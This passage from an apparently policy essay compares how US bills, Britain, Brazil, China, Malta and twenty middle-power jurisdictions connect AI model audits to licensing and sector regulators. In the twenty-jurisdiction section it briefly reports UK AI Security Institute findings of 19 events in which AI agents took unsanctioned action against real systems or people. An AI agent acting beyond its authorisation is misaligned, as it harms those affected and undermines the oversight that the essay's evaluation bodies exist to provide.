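The FRONTIER Act shows how quickly opinion has moved. The June discussion draft that preceded it gave no federal agency a veto over release (IAPP, *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*). Republican congressman Jay Obernolte introduced the Act on 23 July with five cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026), and the House sent it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

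The July bill would have let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, even one a company used only internally. It would also have licensed the outside verifiers and stopped states from passing new laws on some of the same subjects, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, would have reported every year on whether the auditors remained independent of the AI industry. This is a useful safeguard because the reports would cover the whole market as well as individual auditors. Lori Trahan's revised version drops the limits on stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

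The MONITOR Act comes closest to connecting an audit to a licence. An outside body would test the model, and a government office would decide whether the developer could release it. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. If the developer chose and paid the outside body, that body would have an auditor's usual conflict of interest.

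The SAFE AI Act draft would avoid that problem by having the government test models, both before a company uses them internally and before it releases them. But the regulator would both examine a model and decide whether to allow it, as the FDA does with medical devices. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would let the Commerce Secretary order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not apply until July 2028.

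Anthropic's draft places the fewest barriers between a developer and the market. It would not license evaluators, so the government could not revoke the licence of one that was too lenient. Requiring the government to convince a court would protect companies from hasty or politically motivated orders, but it could also leave a dangerous model in use while lawyers argued about whether the risk was imminent.

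### What the bills leave to sector agencies

All these proposals target models, and none divides the testing by field. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have had little effect on most AI products. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to do that many, and 10,000 such chips would need about 116 days.

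The X-ray tool would be far below the threshold. A company that bought access to a frontier model and built a triage tool on it would not count as a frontier developer either, because the definition covers only those who train such a model. The FDA would therefore continue to regulate these tools, and the new regulator would examine the frontier model.

For medicine, this is close to having a central body test the model and a sector body test the application. It would work less well for recruitment, since no federal agency licenses hiring tools. If the new regulator found that a model rates older applicants unfairly, it would have no sector commission to pass the finding to. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces the law against discrimination at work, but it acts after the harm has occurred.

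A computation threshold is also a poor guide to how a model will behave. A developer with better training methods could get the same abilities from fewer operations and stay below the threshold, where the rules do not apply.

### Existing regulators in Britain and sector authorities in Brazil

Britain relies on its existing regulators. In a March 2023 white paper, the government set out five principles, including safety, fairness and the chance to contest a decision, and asked each regulator to apply them within its own field. The regulators of competition, finance, data protection and communications share their work on digital services through a forum. No central body can order a regulator to change its findings.

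Relying on existing regulators keeps decisions with people who know the field, but each regulator can use only the powers it already has. The MHRA can keep an unsafe X-ray tool off the market. Under the Automated Vehicles Act, the government will be able to refuse authorisation to a self-driving car. No regulator can do the same to a tool that shortlists job applicants, because employers don't need permission to use one.

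An audit can be useful even without a licensing requirement. In 2024 Britain's data protection regulator published the results of audits of companies that sell AI recruitment tools and had agreed to take part. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with particular protected characteristics, and some guessed applicants' gender or ethnicity from their names. The regulator made almost 300 recommendations. These audits are the closest existing example of what a recruitment commission would do, though no company's right to sell depended on the result and a worse company could have declined to take part.

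Brazil's bill is the clearest attempt to divide the work by sector in an AI law. In the version the Senate passed in December 2024 and sent to the Chamber of Deputies, regulators of fields such as health and finance would supervise AI in those fields. The national data protection authority would coordinate them, set general rules, and take full responsibility for AI in any economic activity without a sector regulator.

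That last provision would settle who deals with a product such as the companion chatbot. But the data protection authority might end up responsible for many unrelated products, with too few people who understand any of them.

The bill relies heavily on companies to assess the impact of their own high-risk systems, and it doesn't create a general licence. Its sector authorities would therefore be more like supervisors who can investigate and punish than like licensing authorities or commissions. Only a regulator that already has licensing power, such as a health regulator that licenses devices, could use an AI assessment in a licensing decision.

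### China's filings

China's rules for generative AI work more like a licence in practice than they appear to on paper. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The local office of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, reviews the application before the national office does. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed this filing.

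The company can do the security assessment itself or hire someone else. A technical standard from February 2024 set out the method. The company had to draw 1,000 test questions at random from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers had to be acceptable. In a separate test with questions it ought to refuse, the model had to refuse at least 95 per cent.

The standard covers political content as well as discrimination and other harms, so a model can fail for answers that criticise the government. A high score is weak evidence that a product is safe for patients or fair to job applicants.

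A company building an application on a model that has already passed can usually complete a simpler local registration. This saves work, as a shared model audit would, but the lighter check is more suitable for a writing assistant than for a triage tool.

Other regulators deal with some of those dangers. The medicines regulator reviews diagnostic software, for instance, and the industry ministry controls which vehicles may go on sale. China has a strong central gatekeeper for the content AI produces for the public, and separate regulators for some of its uses. The gatekeeper receives the company's assessment and decides the result, with no independent commission between them.

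### Malta's technology authority

Several years before the AI Act, Malta separated technical audits from permission to operate. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority began with blockchain systems and later extended its scheme to AI. A registered auditor examines a system and reports to the authority, which decides whether to certify it. The scheme is voluntary for most products.

Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that the law should make audits compulsory because of an activity's risks, not because a product contains AI. An insurer can discriminate with a neural network, a simple formula or a human clerk, and the customer suffers in each case. They also doubt that a law could draw a clear line between AI and other software.

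Under this approach, a sector authority decides when an audit is necessary, and the technology authority provides the system for carrying it out. The financial regulator required these audits for cryptocurrency businesses, and the health authority required one for the national COVID-19 tracing app. If the health authority also required an audit for AI diagnosis, the X-ray company would need a good technical report to satisfy it.

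This reverses the usual hub-and-spoke design by putting the technical work in the centre and letting the sectors decide what to do with it. A small country may find this attractive, because it needs only one group of people who can supervise software auditors. The weakness is that a health authority has to recognise a dangerous product before it can ask for an audit.

Ellul and McCarthy were the authority's chair and chief executive, so they had reason to think well of it. Their two examples of compulsory audits show that sector authorities were willing to use the scheme, but neither example is mainly about AI or shows whether the audits found faults or made products safer. As an EU member, Malta now also has to apply the AI Act, which has its own definition of high-risk uses.

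### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues examined rules in places that have no developer of the most advanced models. The sample includes the EU but not the United States or China. They looked for duties to assess severe risks, arrangements for testing models, bans on particular conduct or capabilities, and systems for reporting serious incidents.

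Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of these areas. But only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to have their models evaluated. Three quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. The guidance and strategy documents were more precise, but they are not binding.

Governments have assigned most of the work to existing institutions. Four in five of the bodies that Schwab and colleagues mapped had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Most binding duties fall on the organisations these bodies already supervised, such as banks, online platforms and public purchasers. Division by sector is common mainly because governments gave a new problem to the regulators they had, so it isn't evidence that they compared this design with a central authority and found it better.

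The connection between testing and permission is much weaker. Governments have set up bodies to evaluate models, but almost none of these bodies has the power to act on its findings. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported 19 events, across ten rounds of testing, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. In most jurisdictions in the study, an evaluation body that saw something similar could warn the government but not stop a release.

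Bans are nearly four times more likely to concern how someone uses a system than what the system can do, so officials often have to wait for harm before they can enforce them. This delay is less of a problem for a medical regulator that examines each product before sale than for a recruitment regulator that hears only from people who complain.

These figures describe the rules on paper, and a vague provision counts as much as a detailed one. They also leave out rules on narrow products such as the X-ray tool, and many of those rules are binding. The study is therefore better evidence about how the rules treat shared models than about sector regulation as a whole.

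Another difficulty is that the countries in the sample can't license or tax the foreign companies that build the models. Schwab and colleagues discuss an argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and only write fuller documents for countries with stricter rules. Others reply that some European safety measures apply to the model itself, so a developer that adopts them will probably do so worldwide.

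Even a small country has some power over the products sold in its own market. It may be unable to make a foreign developer retrain a model that misreads decimal points, but its medical regulator can refuse to license a triage tool built on that model until the seller shows that the tool reads a dose of 2.5 milligrams correctly.
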